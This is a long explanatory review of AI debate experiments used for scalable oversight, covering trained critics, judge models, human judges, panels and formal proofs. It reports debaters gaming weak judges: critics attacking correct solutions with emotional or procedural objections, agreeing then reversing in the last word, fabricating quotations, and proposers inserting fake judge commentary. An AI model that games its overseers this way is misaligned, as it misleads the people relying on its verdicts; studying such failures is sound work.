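Wells and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to play both proposer and critic. They used the harder problems from the MATH dataset, with Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the shorter version of the debate, the critic replied once to the solution. In the longer version, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then made a final statement, so the critic spoke last in both.

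With this judge, debate produced more accurate proposers than consultancy, where the proposer has no opponent, but less accurate ones than training on the answer key. In the longer debates, however, the judge agreed with the answer key much less often after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn solutions in strong, emotional language, often saying that they were incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the longer debates, it would first agree that the solution was correct and then attack it in the final statement. Because the critic spoke last, the proposer had no chance to point out the reversal.

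In an invented example of the demand for proof, a problem asks how many positive whole numbers divide 360. The proposer writes 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 and answers 24, which is correct. The critic correctly points out that the proposer never proved the rule for counting divisors, but the problem asked only for a number.

The critic argues that the proposer failed to meet its burden of proof, as a policy debater might argue about the other team. It doesn't claim that the answer is anything other than 24. The objection is procedural, since it would apply word for word if the proposer had multiplied badly and answered 20.

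An objection that a critic raises against every solution should not change a careful judge's mind. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the solution is correct after the objection = odds before × P(objection | correct) / P(objection | wrong).

If the critic objects every time, both probabilities are 1 and the objection doesn't change the odds, but the Llama judge still treated it as evidence.

The judge's instructions may have made this easier. Wells and colleagues asked the judge to assess whether the proposed solution was valid. "Valid" could mean that the answer is right or that every step is proved, while their own accuracy measure checked only the answer. A critic that persuades the judge to adopt the stricter reading can defeat a correct answer without finding a mistake. On this view, demanding proof is also a definitional move, but it concerns the meaning of "valid" rather than the meaning of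 the problem.

Wells and colleagues weren't sure they had chosen the right three verdicts and thought changing them might help. But they mostly blamed two other features of the game: the critic had no incentive to be honest, and it spoke last. They suggested that penalizing spurious critiques and making closing statements simultaneous might fix these problems.

### How accuracy can rise while verdicts get worse

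The proposer kept improving even when the judge was likely to reject its solutions. This is possible because training depends on which solutions do better than others, and a low average score doesn't remove that difference. Suppose the judge accepts solutions at these invented rates:

| Stage of training | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Advantage of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
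| Before the critic learns to demand proof | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Afterwards | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

In the second row, the judge marks most of the correct solutions as wrong, but a proposer still does better by being correct. A critic's unfair complaint may therefore do little to worsen the proposer's answers if it hurts every solution.

The damage would be greater if some wrong solutions could avoid the complaint. Suppose a proposer learns to write wrong solutions in the style of a formal proof, and the judge accepts 40% of them. These would do better than short, correct solutions, which the judge accepts 30% of the time, so training would favour the wrong ones.

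The evidence that accuracy improved is also fairly thin. Wells and colleagues reported runs from a single random seed and spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for consultancy. When they replaced the Llama judge with an untrained copy of the debaters' model, the methods no longer differed clearly in accuracy. The critic learned the same kind of attack against that judge, but more slowly and with less effect.

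### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with more capable models and harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that they kept unchanged. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

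In the main version of the debate, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution and the judge then decided. The researchers compared this with a baseline in which the proposer faced the judge alone. They measured how well the judge separated correct from wrong solutions with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

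MCC falls whether the proposer or the critic is fooling the judge. Take 100 invented solutions, of which 70 are correct:

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Accurate verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 63 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 69 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Fooled by the critic | 28 of 70 | 29 of 30 | 57% | 0.37 |

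In the baseline, MCC fell steadily during training, and the proposer's reward rose while its accuracy declined. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| What the proposer trained on | Training runs | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, with no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict, after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

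Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak accuracy at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The upper end of the gap also comes from a single run. They think it matters more that accuracy stayed high. Someone training a model on questions without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy declines after its peak is risky even if the peak is high.

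The lone proposer found several ways to fool the judge. It added commentary written as if it were the judge's or the critic's opinion. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses included such commentary. It also used an authoritative tone and unjustified shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

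One of the baseline's mistakes resembles a redefinition of the question. In the problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first. Each of letters 1 to 7 is then either still on the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders.

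But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be absent, which gives k + 2 possibilities. There are C(7, k) ways to choose which k letters remain, so the correct total is the sum of C(7, k) × (k + 2) for k from 0 to 7, which is 704. The proposer had answered a narrower question, and the judge accepted the extra assumption without asking where it came from. A critic would have had good reason to object to the proposer's reading of this problem.

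### Complaints about ambiguous wording

The critic developed two main strategies in the debates. It pointed out steps that the proposer had actually skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also objected to ambiguities in the problem's wording, such as whether numbers should be real or complex. Kenton and colleagues report that this second strategy occasionally earned part of the reward but rarely won most of the judge's votes.

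This is the closest either experiment came to the definitional moves of competitive debate. As an invented example, suppose a problem asks how many solutions the equation x⁴ = 16 has. There are two among the real numbers, 2 and −2, and two more among the complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers. If the proposer answers "two", the critic can object that the problem never restricts x to real numbers, which would make the answer four.

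Whether this complaint is honest clarification depends on the problem. If earlier parts of the question concern lengths or prices, x is plainly real and the critic is inventing a difficulty. If the question comes from a chapter on complex numbers, the critic is right. The critic earns the judge's votes in both cases, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

Instructions didn't stop the behaviour. The researchers told some critics to act as an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that change the outcome, and told others to present the strongest case against the solution. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end they rarely did, and they picked at wording under both prompts. When the researchers instead told critics to mislead the judge, the critics were pedantic about the problem statement from the start.

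In one published debate, the critic lost after making a complaint about proof like those in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. The problem gives three expressions, log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x, and asks for every x that makes them consecutive terms of a geometric sequence (one where each term is the previous term times a fixed ratio). The proposer answered 64 and 1/4. The critic said the proposer had used its conditions inconsistently and had failed to prove there were no other values. The judge worked through the algebra, found exactly two solutions, and rejected the objection.

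The critic had missed a better definitional argument. When x is 64, the three terms are 6, 4 and 8/3, and the ratio is 2/3. When x is 1/4, they are −2, 0 and 0, and the ratio is 0. Some definitions of a geometric sequence require a nonzero ratio, which would make 64 the only answer. The judge noticed the zero ratio and allowed it. If the critic had objected to it, some of the votes might have changed, and the objection would have raised a real question about what the problem meant.

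An objection that a proposer has "failed to show" something can also be more than a general demand for proof, when it identifies a mistake that changes the answer. In another debate, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression and answered about 15.86. The critic replied that the proposer hadn't shown that this value could occur, and explained that it couldn't because the equation behind it would have only one real solution when the problem needed three. The true minimum is about 15.97.

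The judge's instructions help explain why critics seldom won on wording or completeness. The judge was told to pick the proposer if its final answer was correct, and to expect the critic to look for flaws even in a correct solution. A judge that can work out the answer has little need to decide whether every step meets some standard of proof.

The instructions did leave one opening for definitional maneuvering. A proposer could use well-known undergraduate mathematics without proof, but the judge was to count a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced result without proving it. The judge decided which results were advanced, so a critic could win against a correct answer by persuading the judge that a theorem was advanced, even though the answer would count as right under the researchers' accuracy measure. The rule had a good purpose, since a proposer might cite theorems that don't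 exist.

### How split votes reward a losing argument

Each debater's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes, so a critic could benefit from making a complaint even if it lost the debate. A critic that won two votes received a reward of 0.25, while one that conceded and won no votes received nothing.

Let q be the chance that any one vote goes to the critic. The critic's average reward is then simply q, so anything that raises q pays, even if q stays far below one half. Under a majority rule, by contrast, the critic would receive 1 for winning at least five votes and 0 otherwise. If the votes are independent, the two rules compare as follows:

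| Effect of the complaint on q | Average gain when votes are averaged | Average gain under a majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 20% | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| From 40% to 60% | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The first row corresponds to something like a complaint about real and complex numbers that occasionally fools the judge. Averaging rewards it about fifteen times as much as a majority rule would. When the solution is correct, a small gain like this may be the best the critic can get, and over many debates training will strengthen the habit of making such complaints.

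A majority rule wouldn't be a clear improvement, though. In the second row, it doubles the reward for a misleading complaint that can tip a judge whose votes are evenly split. It would also give the critic almost no credit for a true objection that wins only two of eight votes. Kenton and colleagues averaged the votes to make the reward less noisy, which helps a model learn from small improvements in either true objections or misleading ones.

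Complaints about wording or missing proof may also carry over easily to new problems, because nearly any solution leaves something undefined or unproved. Kenton and colleagues found a similar effect in proposers, which kept more of their reward gains on new problems when trained on the judge's verdicts than when trained on the answer key. The researchers suggest that the judge makes similar mistakes across all problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one.

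In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say they mostly don't mind what the critic says as long as the proposer becomes more accurate, since users get only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and accept that it may lie. On this view, a false complaint about wording matters only if it teaches the proposer something bad. It might even teach something useful, since a proposer could avoid the complaint by writing "taking x to be real" at the start of its solution.

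### Why critics needed a word limit

When Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem. The judge favoured long critiques, even of correct solutions. The team also reported in a post that accuracy collapsed in these early runs. The critic had a further advantage because it saw the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer had to prepare for every possible attack.

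The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and took reward away from critics that exceeded the limit. The limit applied only to what the judge saw, so the critic could still reason privately at length. Training was stable at all three limits. At 150 words, critics used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy held up.

Word limits make it harder for a critic to win by quantity, as fast-talking policy debaters sometimes do, because it has to choose its best objection. They do less to stop a complaint about wording, such as "The problem doesn't say that x is real," which takes eight words to make and may take fifty to answer properly. In the main version of this debate, the proposer couldn't reply, so the judge had to work out the answer to the objection alone.

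A word limit that keeps the critic from overwhelming the judge may also keep it from explaining a real ambiguity. Kenton and colleagues worry that a critic may not have room to explain a subtle error. The physics debaters of 2019 had a similar problem when they tried to explain an opponent's change of meaning in 250 characters.

A separate test suggests that critics had trouble convincing the judge of true points. The researchers held the proposer fixed and trained a critic with the answer key. When they rewarded the critic for saying whether a solution was correct, it learned to do so fairly well. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade. Evidently, a critic can be able to recognize a correct solution and still earn reward more easily by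 criticizing it.

### Weaker judges and the right to reply

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then seldom solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on the debaters. The critic responded by making up quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it.

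A false claim that someone misread the question is close to a definitional move, but it is easier to refute, because the proposer can point to the question's wording if it gets a turn to reply. When the researchers let the proposer rebut the critique, the weak judge's verdicts improved, and the proposer's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the standard judge and no rebuttal. With the standard judge, adding a rebuttal did not help in early tests.

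In one debate before the weaker judge, the critic named no error and told the judge to look carefully at the part of the solution that used calculus. Such a vague warning suggests a mistake without committing the critic to any claim. The proposer confirmed in its rebuttal that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge ruled for the proposer.

The rebuttals were also flawed as arguments, with proposers using capital letters and accusing the critic of misconduct. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics with the rebuttal than without it, perhaps because it could compare two accounts of the same point.

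A weak judge can be fooled even without a critic, although a large gap in ability between the judge and the model may not be the main reason. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models alone against judges of different sizes on school mathematics. Judges that were initially worse at telling right answers from wrong ones ended up accepting more wrong answers. In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner, but it should have been fooled later if the ability gap determined the timing. With only 12 model-judge pairings, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the judge's initial accuracy from that of the ability gap.

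One of Wang's judges was Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Wells and colleagues used. Over 150 training steps, the share of answers it accepted rose from 60% to 88%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 30%. A lone proposer thus led this judge to accept too many answers, whereas a critic led it to reject too many in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. Its mistakes seem to depend largely on who speaks last.

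### Why the two experiments differ

The two experiments' results for critics are more similar than their headlines suggest. Kenton and colleagues think training models to debate will probably lead them to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them, and their own critics did fool the judge until the team added word limits. With those limits, the critics mostly stopped winning against correct solutions, whereas the critics that Wells and colleagues trained kept getting better at it.

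Kenton and colleagues attribute much of this to the difficulty of the problems. In the other experiment, the model could solve most of the problems before training, so Wells and colleagues limited its written reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 600 words, to leave room for improvement. Easy problems also leave the critic fewer real errors to find. If 95 of 100 solutions are correct, an honest critic can win at most five debates, and in the other 95 it can earn a reward only by misleading the judge. If only 65 are correct, an honest critic can win up to 35, so learning to find real errors brings much more reward.

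The judges' instructions also differed. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so a complaint about missing proof was irrelevant unless it exposed a wrong answer. In the other experiment, the judge assessed validity, which made such a complaint more relevant. This may be the most important difference for definitional and procedural arguments, but neither team tested its effect by changing only the instructions.

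Speaking last is a weaker explanation, because the critic also had the final word in the main DeepMind debates and the judge's MCC held up. But that critic spoke only once, for at most 150 words, and couldn't agree with the proposer and then turn against it. Judge strength probably mattered, since the stronger of the two judges that Wells and colleagues tried took longer to fail, though it did eventually.

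Critics seem to learn to make these complaints through training. In the tests that Elasky and colleagues ran without training, adding a critic cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rate at which they rejected correct ones about the same. The critics that Wells and colleagues trained made judges more sceptical of correct solutions.

A critic may not need training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques for each problem and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critique fixed this, and selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference, though the tests covered only 28 problems and couldn't rule out a small effect. In preliminary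 tests by Kenton and colleagues, however, debates with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline. If Arcadia Alignment's result holds more widely, developers could get most of debate's benefit without rewarding a critic for nitpicking.

Barnes and colleagues had suspected that debate with cross-examination might never settle into stable strategies. In the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from different stages of training against each other and saw no clear cycles. Win rates were fairly steady after about 40% of training. This is only mildly reassuring about the game Barnes and colleagues had in mind, because the DeepMind game was much simpler and had no cross-examination.

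### What an answer key hides

Both experiments depended on problems with known answers, and whoever wrote the answer keys had to choose one reading of each problem. If a problem is ambiguous and the key assumes real numbers, a critic who correctly points out the complex solutions counts as misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues did not publish how many complaints were about wording, or how many of those concerned actual ambiguities, so their finding can't give a rate of unfair definitional moves.

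Such moves are also unusually hard to win with in mathematics, where most terms have agreed definitions and a judge can often calculate the answer under each reading. The chance that the judge adopts a strained reading, p in the earlier formula, is probably low in competition mathematics. A judge can't calculate whether a policy is fair or whether viruses are alive, so an objection that wins two votes out of eight in mathematics might win five on questions like these.

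Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble separating persuasive arguments from sound ones on such questions. For future experiments, they suggest that a more powerful model, kept out of training, could replace the answer key. This would help detect ordinary errors that the weaker judge missed. But if both models accepted the same strained definition, the researchers would see no disagreement to alert them to the problem. People would still have to specify the question's intended meaning, preferably before the debate.

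## Human judges, model judges and panels on disputed factual claims

Factual questions in everyday language leave more room for definitional moves than competition mathematics does. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) examines 24 debates in which the study's strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and the judge made a logical error in eleven of them. The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it to suit its answer.

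This is direct evidence that definitional moves can win an AI debate against the listed answer. It doesn't show how often they succeed, because the researchers looked only at debates the judge got wrong. With twelve cases, the share of the judge's errors that involve such moves could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Some of these debaters may have had a reasonable case under a reading that the answer key doesn't cover.

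### People judging unfamiliar technology

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study with 507 human judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten technical topics such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and 3D-printed organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, using at most 100 words a turn. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. Other judges questioned a single consultant, who defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

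| Format | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 judges is not clearly better than guessing. Because the judges started below 50%, guessing again might explain some of the improvement, but not all of it. Random second guesses would also have moved many judges from right to wrong, and only four changed that way.

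Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debates. In the combined data from the debate and group-discussion experiments, judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, though only about 28% of judgments were that confident.

### A rule against exploiting ambiguity

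To stop debaters from expressing a shared position in different words, Carro and colleagues made each one argue from a general belief about the topic, even if it had information to the contrary. In a debate about supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained the existing market. The false one was that the country had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Under the rule, the debater defending the false statement also had to maintain that nobody had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound.

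Without the rule, that debater could have admitted that Concorde flew and said the statement was about America's own airliner project. Congress funded such a project and cut off the money in 1971, so this defence would have been hard to refute. The rule ties the false statement to a larger falsehood that a judge is more likely to notice. Debates without the rule would probably be harder to judge, but the researchers didn't run any.

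The rule still allows a debater to stretch words in support of its general belief. In the published opening round, the debater on the false side argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." It also wrote about aircraft reaching supersonic speeds "reliably" and "for commercial use". Each qualifier narrows what counts as a supersonic aircraft. The debater on the true side also stretched a word when it claimed that a 1973 ban had constrained a "functioning market", just after saying that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976.

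Careful wording can prevent some of these moves. The general statement about fusion defines "controlled nuclear fusion" as reactions that people start and control in a laboratory, so a debater can't easily argue that fusion counts only if it produces more energy than it uses. The statement about 3D printing doesn't define "human organ", so debaters could dispute whether a small piece of working tissue qualifies. No outside expert checked the statements, so a few of the listed answers may depend on a generous reading.

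### Controversial claims about COVID-19

Judges may be harder to persuade when they already have strong views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancies. It cited sources, and judges could ask questions. Each format had 448 sessions.

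| Judges | Debate: right before and after | Consultancy: right before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven percentage points. Mainstream judges were much more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the difference among sceptics was smaller and not statistically significant.

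The lone consultant did the most harm when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. Only 49% of those judges kept the right answer, and 39.5% of the mainstream judges among them. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. An opponent therefore seems to protect judges who start out right, as well as correcting some who start out wrong.

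Rahman and colleagues give the example of someone who rightly thinks that masks help but may still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. A debater could exploit this by treating the claim as if it meant that cloth masks don't work. The judge would then defend a true belief about masks but give the wrong answer about the comparison. The researchers didn't sort the judges' errors by cause in their main results, so this remains a possibility.

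### Mixed results for model judges

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to AI models. Without any instructions about what to believe, six of the models performed as follows:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
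| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of the models answered so many questions correctly without debate that it could help only a little.

To create more room for improvement, the researchers instructed some judges to start with a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers had told these judges both to respond from the assigned belief and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so some of the difference may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

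Rahman and colleagues had better results with model judges. After debates, models that imitated particular people and their COVID-19 beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for models without such personas and 70.1% for humans. The debaters cited sources that the judges might not have known.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. If so, debate may help less against a definitional move, because the judge can know every relevant fact and still adopt the wrong reading.

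### What debaters believe and who speaks second

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, used questions without a correct answer. The researchers asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated each other before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

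Before some debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge that the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own view. The models often switched to the side the judge would presumably prefer, but rarely switched without a description. A debater that chooses its position to suit the judge might also choose its definitions that way, much as policy debaters adapt to judges' published preferences, though the experiment didn't test this.

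All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. The researchers measured this with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, in which a debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. Carro and colleagues take the advantage of sincere arguments as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, sincere arguments may have won because the judge shared the debaters' views. One question was whether a courtroom judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go free, and a model arguing against the bribe has the easier case whatever it believes.

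In a separate test, GPT-5 compared individual arguments without information about the debater's beliefs, and it rated the insincere ones as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Judges who reward polish could therefore favour arguments that the debater doesn't accept.

Speaking order also affected who won. When debaters took turns, the second speaker could answer the first within each round and had the final word. In five of the six model pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the pair's 290 turn-taking debates. Speaking last is especially useful for a definitional move, because the opponent cannot answer a new reading introduced in the final speech.

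When debaters write their speeches simultaneously, neither gets the last reply, but the judge still reads one speech before the other. In the 2026 study, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side's speech came first and 27.3% when it came second. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in both orders, which balances the bias across an experiment but doesn't help a user who sees a single verdict.

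### When one advocate argues better

Legal cases can be used to measure persuasive skill while keeping the facts fixed. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which at least one judge had dissented. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides. In each run, an AI judge read the facts and two opposing arguments by different models, then decided the case.

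The researchers tested 20 models or model settings as judges, over about 24,000 runs. Each advocate had an equal chance of representing either party, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments should have sided with each about half the time. For two advocates that won m₁ and m₂ of their n cases against each other, the researchers measured a judge's persuadability as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases and the other wins 25, the result is 50/200 = 0.25, the amount by which the stronger advocate's win rate exceeds one half.

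Every judge favoured the stronger of two advocates, which typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to just over 90% of the time. The highest rate was with a DeepSeek model as judge, while the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were generally harder to sway.

These results don't show that the judges made mistakes. The human judges had disagreed about the same cases, so there was no agreed answer, and better arguments ought to have some influence. Suttle (2026) adds in *Judge Dread?*, an article for Irish lawyers, that nobody knows whether human judges would be any less persuadable. A low score isn't necessarily good, because a judge that flips a coin would score close to zero.

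Suttle and Lillis also looked for signs of why the stronger advocates were persuasive. In half the runs, the advocates saw a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the stronger advocates had won by thinking of points that others missed, the summary should have narrowed the gap, but it made little difference for most judges. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged at its higher reasoning setting, for example, the stronger advocate's average advantage was 10.3 percentage points in one condition and 10.7 in the other. That suggests presentation mattered, although a stronger model could also have reasoned more soundly from the same points.

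AI debate normally pits a model against a copy of itself, so the two sides should be about equally skilled. Their arguments may still not be equally persuasive, since an ambiguous question could give the wrong side an attractive reading to defend.

### Why several judges can beat one

If single judges are easy to mislead, a panel might do better. Suppose five judges vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

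P(majority right) = 10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

The panel is right about 68% of the time, eight percentage points more than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet published this reasoning in 1785. *When consensus acquits*, a paper on collective verdicts, explains that the standard theory assumes judges receive independent evidence about the truth.

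A shared ambiguity breaks the assumption that judges err independently. If each of five judges is right 60% of the time, but all adopt the same reading and reach the same verdict, their five votes contain no more information than one, and the panel is also right 60% of the time.

A panel can make a tendency its judges share worse. For example, 80% of questions might be clear, with each judge having a 70% chance of getting them right. The other 20% might contain an ambiguity that misleads most people, so each judge has only a 20% chance of getting those right.

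| Questions | One judge right | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 84% |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 6% |
| All | 60% | 68% |

The panel's overall record improves by the same eight points as before, but on ambiguous questions the wrong answer now wins 94% of the time instead of 80%. A model trained to win before this panel would have a stronger incentive to look for ambiguities, and the panel's good average would hide the problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes a similar distinction for training, between random judge errors, which should average out over time, and systematic ones, which are a concern.

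### How real panels performed

Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, which after the debate meant 47 correct verdicts instead of 45.

Most of the improvement came from the debate. Individual judges in the combined debate and group-discussion data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so pooling three votes added at most a few points. Group discussion didn't improve accuracy either. When groups of two to four people discussed a debate for three to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

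Neither kind of voting significantly improved model judges' accuracy, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with a true general belief and some with a false one. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Pressure to conform explains much of this loss. When three-judge panels of identical models didn't have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panels had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges changed theirs.

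In panels of identical models, judges in a correct minority also seemed to give way more often than judges in an incorrect one. In diverse panels, the pattern was reversed:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who switched | Incorrect minority judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
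| Seven diverse models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The difference between correct and incorrect minorities in the identical three-judge panels wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that false views are more persuasive. A lone judge who resists a strained definition may still give in, because any minority tends to yield.

Shared mistakes limit panels on other tasks too. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that judge whether answers are correct, compared the ten possible three-judge juries from its top five models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. The top judges mostly made the same mistakes, so adding judges seldom corrected them.

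### The case for diverse juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also warn, according to Carro and colleagues, that enlarging a jury doesn't help if its members share a bias. They leave open how to weigh the judges' confidence, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether to combine people with AI models.

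The ambiguous questions in the earlier example show why diversity could help. Suppose only two of the five judges are drawn to the strained reading and are right 20% of the time, while the other three read the question normally and are right 70% of the time. If they vote independently, the majority is right about 51% of the time, up from 6% but still little better than chance.

The experiments give this idea some support. After discussion, accuracy in panels of seven diverse models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in panels of seven identical models it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The diverse panels combined different models with different personas, such as political and religious identities, so the experiments don't show which kind of variety helped. They also didn't test diverse panels that voted without discussion.

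Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial that a jury withstand the most misleading claims a debater could find, as well as typical ones. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tested only average performance, because the debaters had to defend fixed statements and couldn't search for claims that fool the judges. A trained debater could look for a word that every juror misreads the same way, even if the jurors differ in politics, religion and developer.

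## What the formal proofs assume about the judge

Mathematical proofs about debate take the judge's answers as given, so they don't protect against words that every judge misreads. The proofs cover all the strategies a debater could use, including ones that no experiment has tried. They show that debate can extend a judge's verdicts on small claims to much larger questions, but any misreading of a small claim carries over too.

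### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues proved their theorem about an idealised game in which an algorithm, H, replaces the human judge. H reads the question and the debaters' moves and returns true or false. It must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

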